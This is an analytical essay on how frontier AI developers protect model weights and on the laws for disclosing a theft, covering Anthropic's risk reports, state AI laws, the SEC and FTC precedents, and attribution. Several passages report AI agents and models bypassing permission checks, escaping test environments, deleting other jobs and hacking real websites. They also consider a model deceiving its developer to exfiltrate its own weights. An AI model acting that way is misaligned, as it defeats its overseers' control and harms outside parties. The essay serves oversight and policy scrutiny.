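Anthropic publishes more than most developers about how it protects its weights, and it is frank that the protection has a limit. It holds its stronger models to a standard that it calls ASL-3. When it first brought in that standard, in 2025, Anthropic described the security measures as protection against non-state attackers. The February 2026 report spells out who is "explicitly out of scope":

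- state-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example through novel chains of attacks or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources
- sophisticated insiders, meaning those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access

Defending against such attackers, Anthropic wrote, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved."

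The position had not changed by 14 August, when Anthropic published its next *Risk Report* (2026). According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company again excluded state attackers with novel attack chains from those it claims to defend against, and said that no leading developer currently meets the bar of defending against them. It expects the problem to get harder because its computing capacity is growing across suppliers whose security varies, attackers are improving faster than defences, and stealing weights becomes relatively more attractive as developers close off other ways to access their models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) praised the company's openness but thought its security position wasn't good enough. Anthropic's report had revealed an unreleased model more capable than anything the company sells, and thezvi wrote that theft of that model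 would be extremely bad.

Anthropic might still notice a state attacker it considers "out of scope", because the ten controls it lists apply to any intruder. Most aim to keep intruders out or slow them down: a second employee must approve access to the weights, staff computers run only approved software, logins need a physical key, and privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. The egress limits and a central monitoring system, which collects logs and flags unusual activity, bear directly on noticing a theft. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the controls work, because the August report attaches caveats to six of the ten and Anthropic has redacted the caveats without saying which controls they concern. There are sensible reasons not to publish a list of weaknesses, but the redactions leave customers and regulators relying on the company's own assurances.

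On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. According to a summary of the story, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below RAND's level 3, which is meant to stop crime syndicates but not state hackers. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) instead places both below level 3. Anthropic objected that the reviewers had no access to its internal systems.

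The objection is fair as far as the exact rating goes. Several safeguards that separate one RAND level from the next, such as independent layers of security or an insider-threat programme, are hard to assess from outside, and reviewers without access could have rated the company too low or too high. But the broad finding hardly depends on those safeguards. Anthropic had said in its reports that it was not defending against determined state attackers, and *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the security of developers' internal models, also put the leading companies at roughly SL3. Nobody involved seems to argue that either company has reached SL4.

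There is less evidence about OpenAI, but outsiders have got in at least twice. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into its internal messaging system and took information about its technology. In 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into the company with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Getting into a company's network or chat system falls far short of stealing the weights, but neither intruder appears to have had resources close to a state's.

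*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in April 2026 in which contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to the company's models. The key gave them access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from general release because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors could use the models but did not get the weights.

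The response was fast, but nearly all of those two weeks had passed before the company knew anything was wrong. In two weeks, a thief could copy about 12 terabytes at the loosest cap in the table above, but only about an eighth of a terabyte at the tightest. Those responsible were contractors, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably take more care to stay hidden.

Another incident in the August report came to light by accident. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to launch further agents that skipped the usual permission checks and that Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover. Anthropic discovered them when one deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster, apparently by mistake, much as InfoTrax discovered its breach when a disk filled up. Anthropic believes the agent meant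 to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm it, because there is no monitoring record to check. The company has since added controls that would probably have stopped the agents, though its monitoring still does not cover all use of such clusters.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another case, in which filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for nearly a year on traffic from outside contractors. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have caught, so there was nothing to prompt a review. thezvi adds a third example, which is closer to the theft of weights. During a set of tests, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and on three occasions they hacked real websites. The company noticed only when trouble at OpenAI led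 it to review its records.

These were failures to keep track of the company's own AI systems, so they don't directly measure how well Anthropic would detect a human intruder. The systems that hold the weights are the ones it guards most closely, and they may have much better monitoring than a contractor's platform or a test environment. Anthropic also deserves some credit for the incidents being public. But monitoring of outgoing traffic ought to catch an unintended connection to the internet, and in the tests nobody caught it until the company had a reason to look.

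## Whether a detected theft has to be disclosed

As of December 2026, no American law requires a developer that discovers a theft of its model weights to tell anyone merely because the weights were copied. Existing disclosure duties depend on a further consequence, such as the loss of personal data, a material effect on investors, or an injury. A European code of practice treats the theft of weights as reportable in itself, but reports under it are confidential.

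The table lists the main duties. The federal rule for critical infrastructure is not yet in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Duty | What sets it off | Deadline | Who receives the report | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State breach laws | An intruder acquires personal information, such as Social Security numbers | 30 days in California and New York, varies elsewhere | The people affected and often the state attorney general | Usually |
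| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A public company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material | Four business days after that decision | The SEC and investors | Yes, but the US Attorney General can delay it |
| CIRCIA, the federal critical infrastructure law (as proposed) | A substantial cyber incident at a covered company | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | No |
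| California's SB 53 | Theft of weights that results in death or injury, and certain other AI incidents | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Only anonymised yearly summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Only anonymised yearly summaries |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | Only anonymised yearly summaries |
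| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident, including theft of weights | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The European AI Office | No |

### A theft of weights and nothing else

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a developer's best model, leaves customer data alone, and has so far hurt nobody.

The state breach laws would not apply to a theft of weights. All fifty states have one, and they cover personal information, which usually means a name together with something like a Social Security, driving licence or bank account number. Weights arguably contain such information, because models memorise some of their training text and researchers have got them to repeat names and phone numbers from it. California's general privacy law recognises that AI systems can hold personal information if they can output it. But the state's breach law has its own, narrower definition, and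 a developer's lawyers could easily advise that copied weights fall outside it.

The SEC's rule is the American rule most likely to force a public statement. It requires a public company to report a material incident within four business days, which the website Tech Jacks Solutions compares with the 72 hours in Illinois. The four days begin when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would think it important, and the company must not unreasonably delay that decision. A company whose value rests mainly on its models could hardly argue that the theft of its best one was immaterial. Google or Microsoft could more easily make that argument because they have large businesses elsewhere. The rule doesn't apply to privately held developers.

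A state intrusion can become public this way even when no consumer data is involved. In January 2024 Microsoft filed a report under Item 1.05 a week after detecting Russian state hackers in the email accounts of some of its senior leaders. It had not yet decided whether the intrusion would materially affect its finances.

The US Attorney General can delay such a report if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days, followed by another 30, and 60 more in extraordinary national security cases. AT&T used this exception in 2024, after hackers copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. It learned of the theft in April, the Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and the company told the public in July. A foreign state's theft of model weights would fit the exception at least as well.

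The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) may eventually cover a detected theft of model weights. Congress passed it in 2022 and left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule. The rule reached the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

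The 2024 proposal would probably have covered a leading AI developer. It applied to companies in a critical infrastructure sector, such as information technology, that either exceeded a small-business threshold or met a separate test (Cleary Gottlieb, 2024). These companies had to report incidents including a "substantial loss of confidentiality" of an information system, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report. The theft of model weights looks like such a loss, and the proposal did not also require stolen personal data or an injury. The final version may be narrower, since many commenters asked CISA to cut the scope. The text sent to the White House is not public, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

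*Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes coming rules that would also make contractors, including AI developers that sell to the government, report breaches within 72 hours. The rules protect "controlled unclassified information", a category of sensitive government data. A commercial model's weights would not normally belong to it, so the duty would apply only if the intruder had also reached the government's files.

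The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. Developers that sign the Code of Practice for such models, published in July 2025, agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The code expressly includes the exfiltration of model weights, meaning their unauthorised transfer out of the developer's systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta refused. The AI Office is therefore the only regulator that an American signatory has clearly promised to tell if a spy agency copies its weights.

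### The injury limit in the state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to report a "critical safety incident". All three definitions begin with unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or exfiltration. But *California SB 53* (2025) counts such an event only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same limit, word for word, so none of the three laws would require the developer in this example to report the theft.

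The limit was a late addition in California, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. New York's original RAISE Act was broader. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* reports that it covered the compromise or release of weights if there was demonstrable evidence that this increased the risk of critical harm. A hostile state's theft of a leading model would very likely have met that test even if no one was injured. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and the amending bill of January 2026 replaced the definition with California's.

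Summaries of these laws can make the limit easy to miss. MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to model weights among the events a company must report but does not mention injury. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* comes closer by referring to access to weights that causes "harm", but financial or strategic harm would not be enough under this part of the definition.

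The rest of the definition does not fill the gap. One part covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized, which can mean more than $1 billion in property damage. Stolen weights might well be worth that much, but the damage has to arise from something a model does, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. New York's act also excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares. If the intruders had used an AI agent that did the hacking on its own, a lawyer could try to bring the theft under this part, but would have to argue that the developer lost property even though it still has the weights.

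Another part of the definition applies, even without any injury, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer might well have to file a report within days if its model tricked it and smuggled out its own weights, but could keep quiet if a foreign intelligence service took the same file. The public has reason to worry about both, and it is hard to see why only one should require a report.

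All three laws also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it applies only if the incident already counts as a critical safety incident. A developer that expected the thief to use the model in an attack next week would still not have to report the theft under these provisions until someone had been hurt.

A duty could arise later, if the stolen model contributed to a death. To report it, the developer would have to learn of the death and connect it with a copy of its model running in another country's data centre. In California the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's 72 hours can also start when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident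 has occurred. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the deadline by not drawing the obvious conclusion, but it doesn't help much if only a foreign government has the facts.

New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. The same penalties apply if the developer fails to follow its own published safety framework, so a company could bind itself to more than the statute requires by promising in its framework to report any theft of weights.

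Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. If so, that standard includes the injury limit, and another state that copies it will probably copy the limit too. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the state law's definitions of who and what counts as "frontier", but this requirement doesn't cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

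### OpenAI's silence in 2023

In one well-documented case, a leading developer discovered a theft and decided not to announce it. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a company meeting that April and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI.

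The *New York Times* revealed the break-in in July 2024, more than a year later, citing two people who knew about it. According to these people, the executives saw no need for a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also saw no danger to the country's security, since they took the intruder for a private person and knew of no link to another state.

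The point about customers closely matches the state breach laws, which require notice when personal information is lost but do not cover trade secrets. A company guided by those laws will treat the theft of its most important technology as an internal matter. The belief about the hacker's identity is harder to assess because OpenAI never involved the agency best placed to check it.

The newer laws would not have changed much. The hacker took ideas, not weights, so the state AI laws would not have applied even if they weren't limited to incidents involving injury. The European code might have covered the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach, but the public would not have seen the report. Insiders revealed this intrusion, which they could do only because the company had told its whole staff. After a theft of weights, executives might tell far fewer people.

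### The disclosures of 2026

Three years later the leading developers were much more open about a different kind of security failure. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment. The incident involved Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment and others called for more transparency. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began a review that uncovered three break-ins by its own models during tests, and it reported them on 30 July.

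Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed a month later. The company called the incidents partly a failure of operational security, listed its new safeguards, and announced plans for an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It had also paused some of its testing and training while it made changes. Anthropic told the public much more than OpenAI did in 2023, and none of the US reporting laws above clearly required it to.

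Members of Congress wanted more. Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, led a letter to Anthropic on 10 August, and the company answered on 24 August. In a follow-up of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the answer "insufficient" and complained that Anthropic had not released its logs. Among the questions he said it had not fully answered were:

- how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, and whether Anthropic had told any government body, affected party or the public
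- which internal systems a compromised model could reach
- what rules decide when staff must escalate an incident to the leadership and report it to the government
- whether Anthropic could now say that the three incidents were the only ones

Casar's letter asked for full answers by 15 September, but it had no legal force, since only a committee or a chamber of Congress can compel a company to answer. The letter also followed the company's own disclosure, without which Casar would have had nothing to ask about.

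A 72-hour reporting deadline is of little use if the engineer who sees the evidence doesn't recognise it, or if the people who have to file the report never hear about it. By Casar's account, an internal team at OpenAI saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated it, and the company made its announcement about two months later. Anthropic didn't notice its earliest incident, from April, for roughly three months.

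These disclosures do not show that the same companies would announce a theft of weights. The incidents reached real systems belonging to outsiders, who might have noticed and spoken up. If a developer's weights are copied, the developer and the thief may be the only ones who know. The companies could also present the incidents as research findings about how models behave, whereas a theft would mostly show customers and investors that the company had failed to protect its main asset. Other lapses became public without any decision to disclose them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

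### Whether a report would reach the FTC

If a developer did report stolen weights, the FTC would be sure to see the report only if it was public. An SEC filing would be enough, because FTC staff can read it and the press would cover it within hours.

The confidential reports might reach the FTC if state officials choose to share them. California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general may pass incident reports to the federal government, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Illinois has nearly the same rule. New York's office may send reports to other governmental entities as it sees fit. An official who received a report of state-backed theft would probably think first of the FBI or CISA. But the reporting sections of these laws don't stop the FTC from using what it receives, so a phone call could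 be enough to prompt an investigation.

CIRCIA is much stricter. It bars federal, state and local governments from using information obtained "solely" through a CIRCIA report to regulate the company that filed it, including through an enforcement action. The bar does not apply to agencies that let companies satisfy the agency's reporting requirements by filing with CISA. A separate provision keeps the report itself out of evidence in court and before regulators. The FTC could still act on a newspaper story about the same theft, because the story would be a separate source. But opening a case based only on the CIRCIA report would invite an immediate challenge.

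Voluntary reporting to CISA leads to much the same result. As Mascellino notes, CISA can protect such reports from disclosure under a programme for critical infrastructure information, and the law behind that programme also restricts their direct use in civil cases without the company's consent. So CISA, the federal agency most likely to hear about a theft of weights, could give the FTC very little usable information.

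The FTC has tried to create its own disclosure duty. In 2022 its staff wrote that a company may violate Section 5 if it fails to disclose information that would help people reduce foreseeable harm from a breach, whether or not a breach notification law applies. This reasoning fits stolen passwords, which customers can change. It is a weak argument for disclosing a theft of model weights, because an AI developer's customers could do almost nothing to protect themselves. The developer would run a greater risk if it kept advertising its protection of the weights after it knew the protection had failed, since the advertising could be deceptive.

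A developer already under FTC investigation for its security practices could not safely hide a theft relevant to that investigation. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach at the company. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the breach secret. New management disclosed it a year later, and in 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the FTC's investigation.

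### Confidential reports or publication

Confidentiality has advantages when the thief is a state. The intruder may not know that the developer has noticed, and investigators may want to watch before shutting the intruder out. A detailed public report could show other attackers which controls had failed and whether anyone had fixed them. If the government learned of the theft by spying on the thief, publication could expose the source. Companies also tend to speak more freely when a report can't be used against them, which is the reasoning behind CIRCIA's ban on using reports for enforcement. CISA's Chris Butera argues for sharing on the grounds that "one organization's detection is another's protection", and a confidential report is enough for that if CISA passes the warning on.

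Critics of the SEC's rule also say that disclosure helps criminals. Several banking associations asked the SEC in 2025 to withdraw Item 1.05, arguing in part that ransomware gangs use the threat of disclosure as leverage. In 2023, one gang reported a victim, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the gang's attack. This objection is weak when the thief is a spy agency.

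The events of July 2026 are good evidence for making incident reports public. Anthropic found its three incidents because it read about OpenAI's, and Casar saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would have caught them. A confidential report to a state emergency office might have gone unshared for months. The office may pass a report on but does not have to, and nobody outside would know whether it had. The yearly summaries are a poor substitute because they must be anonymous and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. There are so few frontier developers that an honest account of one theft could easily identify the company.

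Publication also lets people other than the regulator react. Customers can ask whether the company protects their own data any better, investors can revalue the company, and Congress can ask for logs. Publication gives the FTC the kind of trigger it is used to. But a company that knows it will have to publish has a reason to search less thoroughly for intruders, or to describe what it finds as unconfirmed suspicious activity. Confidential reporting weakens that incentive without removing it, since executives may still fear that the report will leak.

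A reasonable compromise, based on the SEC's delay provision, would be for the developer to report the theft confidentially within days and publish a short notice after a set period. By then the developer should have fixed the security flaw, and the notice need not explain how the intruder got in. Cases that rest on secret intelligence would still need an exception, which governments would be tempted to use often. In ordinary cases, though, a delay of 120 days, the SEC's maximum, would hardly hinder the FTC, since its cases usually take years.

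## Whether the attacker has to be identified

The FTC does not need to know who broke into a company before it acts. It has settled with the credit bureau Equifax and the hotel company Marriott over intrusions that American officials blamed on China, and it did not name China in either case. The attacker's identity matters more for criminal charges and sanctions, though it can also affect how a company defends itself.

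### How investigators identify an attacker

Investigators start with what the intruder left behind, such as malicious code and the addresses of the servers the attack came from. They seldom catch anyone in the act, as Kuehn (2023) explains, so they reconstruct the intrusion afterwards and compare its traces and methods with those of known groups. At Marriott, security firms found code that Chinese hackers had used before, according to the privacy association IAPP. Such a match is evidence of who the attacker was but not proof, because hackers share and steal one another's tools.

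Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that used Claude to help it spy on Ukrainian and other European governments. Anthropic linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian state hackers blamed for the SolarWinds intrusion, because its methods and targets fitted Russian espionage and public reporting supported the same conclusion. The company also warned that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI now lets one person run a campaign that recently needed a skilled team.

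Technical traces may lead to a machine, or sometimes to a person, but tying that person to a government usually takes more information. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) lists informants, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics among the sources. Intelligence agencies normally rate their confidence in an attribution as low, moderate or high, but the public often sees only the conclusion. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, studied official attributions by four governments and found that only some mentioned evidence and few gave a level of confidence.

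### Why governments are slow or silent

The Equifax hackers sent their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and wiped log files every day to hide their activity, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*. American investigators needed other governments' help to get evidence from abroad. Attorney General Barr (2020) said in *U.S. Dept. of Justice, Chinese Accused of Equifax Hack, Feb. 10, 2020* that the charges followed two years of investigation.

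Most attributions come faster than that, within four months of an incident's start, according to EuRepoC, a European database of cyber incidents. Official statements and criminal charges take longer. The figure includes cases in which the hackers named themselves, which a spy agency would not do, and it leaves out intrusions that nobody has found.

Private companies can often name an attacker sooner than governments. In March 2022, the security firm SentinelLabs linked the previous month's attack on the satellite company Viasat to Russia. The United States and its allies followed in May. ITPro's *Five Eyes and US governments finally confirm Russia was behind Ukrainian government* explains that they took longer because they require more certainty before going public.

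A government may also know who the attacker is and say nothing, to protect a source, keep watching the intruder or avoid a dispute during trade talks. Egloff writes in *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?* that public attribution serves different purposes in the short and long term. A government that expects no benefit from naming the attacker has little reason to do so.

The United States also spies on other countries, which makes it reluctant to treat spying as a crime. Barr said it does not normally charge foreign soldiers or intelligence officers for what they do outside the United States. He said the Equifax case was an exception because the hackers stole civilians' data indiscriminately, and he mentioned earlier exceptions for hackers who stole intellectual property for their country's private sector. The theft of model weights for a state's own intelligence service might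 fit neither exception.

This silence could stop the FTC from acting, but only because it would hide the theft itself. Once the FTC knows of a theft, it can proceed without learning who did it.

### What the Equifax and Marriott dates show

| | Equifax | Marriott (Starwood network) |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders got in | May 2017 | July 2014 |
| Company detected them | July 2017 | September 2018 |
| Company told the public | September 2017 | November 2018 |
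| US officials publicly blamed China | February 2020 | December 2018 |
| FTC announced a settlement | July 2019 | October 2024 |

Equifax lost the personal information of about 147 million people. The FTC announced a settlement with the company on 22 July 2019, more than six months before the Justice Department announced charges against four Chinese military officers for the theft. The FTC referred to the attackers only as "multiple hackers". Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, including $300 million for a consumer fund. The states and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau helped the FTC. The FTC could also still ask courts to order repayment under Section 13(b), until the Supreme Court ended that use of the section in 2021.

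In the Marriott case, the accusation came first. Hackers had spent more than four years inside the network of Starwood, a hotel group that Marriott bought in 2016. NPR's *Chinese Hackers Are Likely Responsible For Marriott Data Breach, Reports Say* recounts that less than two weeks after Marriott announced the breach, anonymous officials linked it to China's Ministry of State Security, though they cautioned that the investigation was unfinished. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo then publicly blamed China, according to The New Republic's *The secretary of state has accused China of hacking the Marriott*. China denied involvement in both the Marriott and Equifax hacks. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Charges Four Chinese Military Hackers in Huge Equifax Data Breach* (2020) reported that after the Equifax charges, China's foreign ministry said the government and military "never engage in cyber theft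 of trade secrets".

On 9 October 2024, nearly six years after Pompeo's accusation, the FTC and the states announced their settlements with Marriott (Alston & Bird, 2024). The FTC made its order final that December. Marriott paid the states $52 million and the FTC nothing. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Marriott International, Inc*, calls the intruders "malicious actors" and never mentions China.

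That omission may have made the case easier. The hackers got more than five million unencrypted passport numbers, and the FTC argued that consumers were likely to be harmed because identity thieves buy such numbers on the dark web. A Chinese intelligence officer would more likely use them to track people's travel. If Marriott had fought the case, it could have argued that a spy agency was unlikely to use the data for fraud. Naming a state as the thief can therefore weaken an unfairness claim, which requires consumer injury. An AI developer could make a similar argument about stolen weights.

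### The defence that nobody could stop a state

A company accused of poor security after a state intrusion can argue that no reasonable level of security would have stopped an attacker with a government's money and patience. The FTC's standard does not require perfect protection, and a court might sympathise with a hotel chain that had to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service.

The reply fits the facts of these two cases badly. In March 2017 Equifax was alerted to a critical flaw in Apache Struts, software it used. Its security team ordered staff to install the patch within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they had, and the system stayed unpatched until July. According to the Justice Department, the Chinese officers got in through a flaw in Apache Struts. The FTC alleged that the intruders then found administrators' credentials in plain text, and that Equifax had not separated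 its databases well enough to contain them. FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter called the breach "preventable", according to JD Supra.

The FTC alleged even more basic lapses at Marriott and Starwood. Employees often used default, weak or blank passwords, and some former employees' accounts stayed active. Part of the network ran operating systems too old to receive patches. An earlier investigation had found several of the same weaknesses after an intruder stole payment card details from Starwood.

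State hackers have no reason to use a difficult method when an easy one works, so a state's involvement is little evidence of how hard the break-in was. Even if reasonable security could not have stopped China, it would have protected Marriott's guests from the other thieves who got into the company's own network in 2018 and again in 2020. Marriott's investigators concluded that these intruders were mainly looking for loyalty accounts with enough points to spend.

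A company could still argue that the state would have found another way in. That might matter for an unfairness claim, because the FTC has to connect the poor security with an injury. It matters much less for a deception claim, because whether a company's statements about its security were false doesn't depend on who the intruder was. Equifax, for example, had told consumers it used "reasonable" safeguards, and Starwood had promised "appropriate" ones.

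No court tested the defence in either case, because both companies settled. A leading AI developer would also be in a stronger position than Marriott if it actually had the controls it describes, such as physical login keys and a second employee's approval for access to weights. An intruder who got past those controls might well have needed more sophisticated methods than exploiting an old flaw and a blank password.

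### When the attacker uses an unknown flaw

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. No patch exists, so the FTC could not fault a company for failing to install one. State hackers are among the groups best able to find or buy zero-days, so the strongest version of the defence is that the attacker used one.

But a zero-day often gives an intruder only initial access. The FTC listed seven failures at Marriott, and just one, slow patching, depends on the flaw being known. The others were weak passwords, poor access controls, inadequate firewalls, too little separation between parts of the network, missing multifactor login, and inadequate monitoring and logging. Most of these affect how far an intruder can go and how long they can stay. If an AI developer's weights were stolen over several weeks through an uncapped connection, the developer could not blame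 the whole theft on the unknown flaw that let the intruder in.

The 2023 theft of officials' email from Microsoft's cloud involved both a flaw Microsoft didn't know about and ordinary mistakes. The signing key that the Chinese hackers stole should have worked only for consumer accounts, but an error in Microsoft's code let it work on government accounts too. Microsoft could hardly have patched the error before finding it, but it could have retired the key. In a letter to three federal agencies, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, pointed out that Microsoft should have replaced the key sooner, and that its systems should have rejected the key after it expired in 2021. Wyden (2023) also questioned whether the company had kept the key in a hardware vault, as it advised its customers to do.

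The defence is much more convincing if the developer has good controls at every stage and the attacker needs several unknown flaws in a row, or recruits a trusted employee as well. The FTC weighs the cost of better tools, and its staff have declined to pursue flaws that only a highly sophisticated attacker could exploit, so it would probably have trouble calling such a developer's security unreasonable. But the developer could not say that the attack was unforeseeable. Anthropic has described attacks of this kind in its risk reports and said that it does not claim to stop them. That disclosure makes a deception case harder to bring, but it leaves open whether a company can reasonably hold such valuable weights under protection that it considers too weak against a state attacker. The FTC does not appear to have answered a similar question in any past case.

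### The SEC's cases after SolarWinds

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell investors, went further than the FTC in bringing cases over a known state intrusion. In October 2023 it sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, over the Russian operation that put a backdoor in the company's software. By then the US government had formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the operation.

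In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He rejected the claims about how the company described the attack to investors after discovering it, and the theory that weak cybersecurity broke a rule on internal accounting controls. He let the SEC pursue fraud claims over a "Security Statement" on the company's website, where SolarWinds said it used strong passwords and proper access controls. The SEC alleged that employees knew it did not.

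This surviving part closely resembles an FTC deception case. The statement had been on the website for years before anyone discovered the hack, and its truth did not depend on what Russia did. The court never decided that point, because the SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025.

The SEC had more success with four companies that the same hackers had broken into. In October 2024 they settled without admitting wrongdoing:

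- Unisys, an IT services company, paid $4 million. The SEC said it had described the risk of a breach as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions.
- Avaya, a communications company, paid $1 million. It had mentioned access to a "limited number" of emails but not to at least 145 files in its cloud storage.
- Check Point, a security company, paid $995,000 for describing its intrusion in generic terms.
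- Mimecast, an email security company, paid $990,000. It had played down the theft of its source code and of encrypted customer credentials.

The SEC punished the four companies for what they told investors afterwards, not for failing to keep Russian intelligence out, so the defence that nobody could stop a state was irrelevant. Attribution played a small part in the Avaya case, because the SEC included the likely involvement of a state among the facts the company had left out. The Mimecast case, which involved source code, is the closest to a theft of weights, because both are company secrets that a thief can copy. Two of the five commissioners dissented from the settlements and accused the agency of second-guessing the victims of a crime.

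These cases all required someone to have discovered the theft. They also protected investors, but the FTC would have to show that a misleading statement mattered to consumers.

### Wyden's requests about Microsoft

In his letter of 27 July 2023, Wyden asked the FTC to investigate Microsoft over the stolen email and gave it an unusually good legal argument for doing so. Until December 2022, Microsoft had been under a 20-year FTC order that required a reasonable security programme for Passport, an earlier login service, and for similar services. Wyden argued that Microsoft Account, the service the stolen key belonged to, was Passport's successor. The key had expired while the order was still in force. If Microsoft's handling of the key had broken the order, the FTC could have sought civil penalties, which it normally cannot do for a first offence.

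The Cyber Safety Review Board carried out a review that Wyden had also requested, and in 2024 it called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". The FTC has announced no data security case against the company. It opened a broad antitrust investigation in 2024, and its interest in Microsoft's cloud business had grown after a series of security incidents, according to Fortune (2024). Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that the investigation was continuing in February 2026, with the FTC asking competitors about Microsoft's licensing.

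On 10 September 2025 Wyden again asked the FTC to investigate Microsoft. His letter (Wyden, 2025) mentioned the email theft and a newer hack of Microsoft's SharePoint software by a group linked to China, but it was mostly about criminals. His main example was a ransomware attack on Ascension, a hospital system, in which hackers took data on 5.6 million patients by exploiting an encryption method from the 1980s that Windows still supported by default. *Push for FTC to Investigate Microsoft* (Harris, 2025) reports that the FTC acknowledged the letter and declined to comment further. Again, no public case has followed.

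The FTC may have investigated the email theft without announcing it. Still, the public knew about the theft, the government had blamed China, a federal board had examined the company's mistakes, and a senator had asked for action. A secret theft of weights would lack these conditions. Most of the known harm from the email theft fell on government agencies, which may have made it seem like someone else's responsibility. Under the general five-year limit on federal civil penalties, the FTC has until December 2027 at the latest to seek penalties for violations of the Passport order.

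### Naming the companies behind distillation

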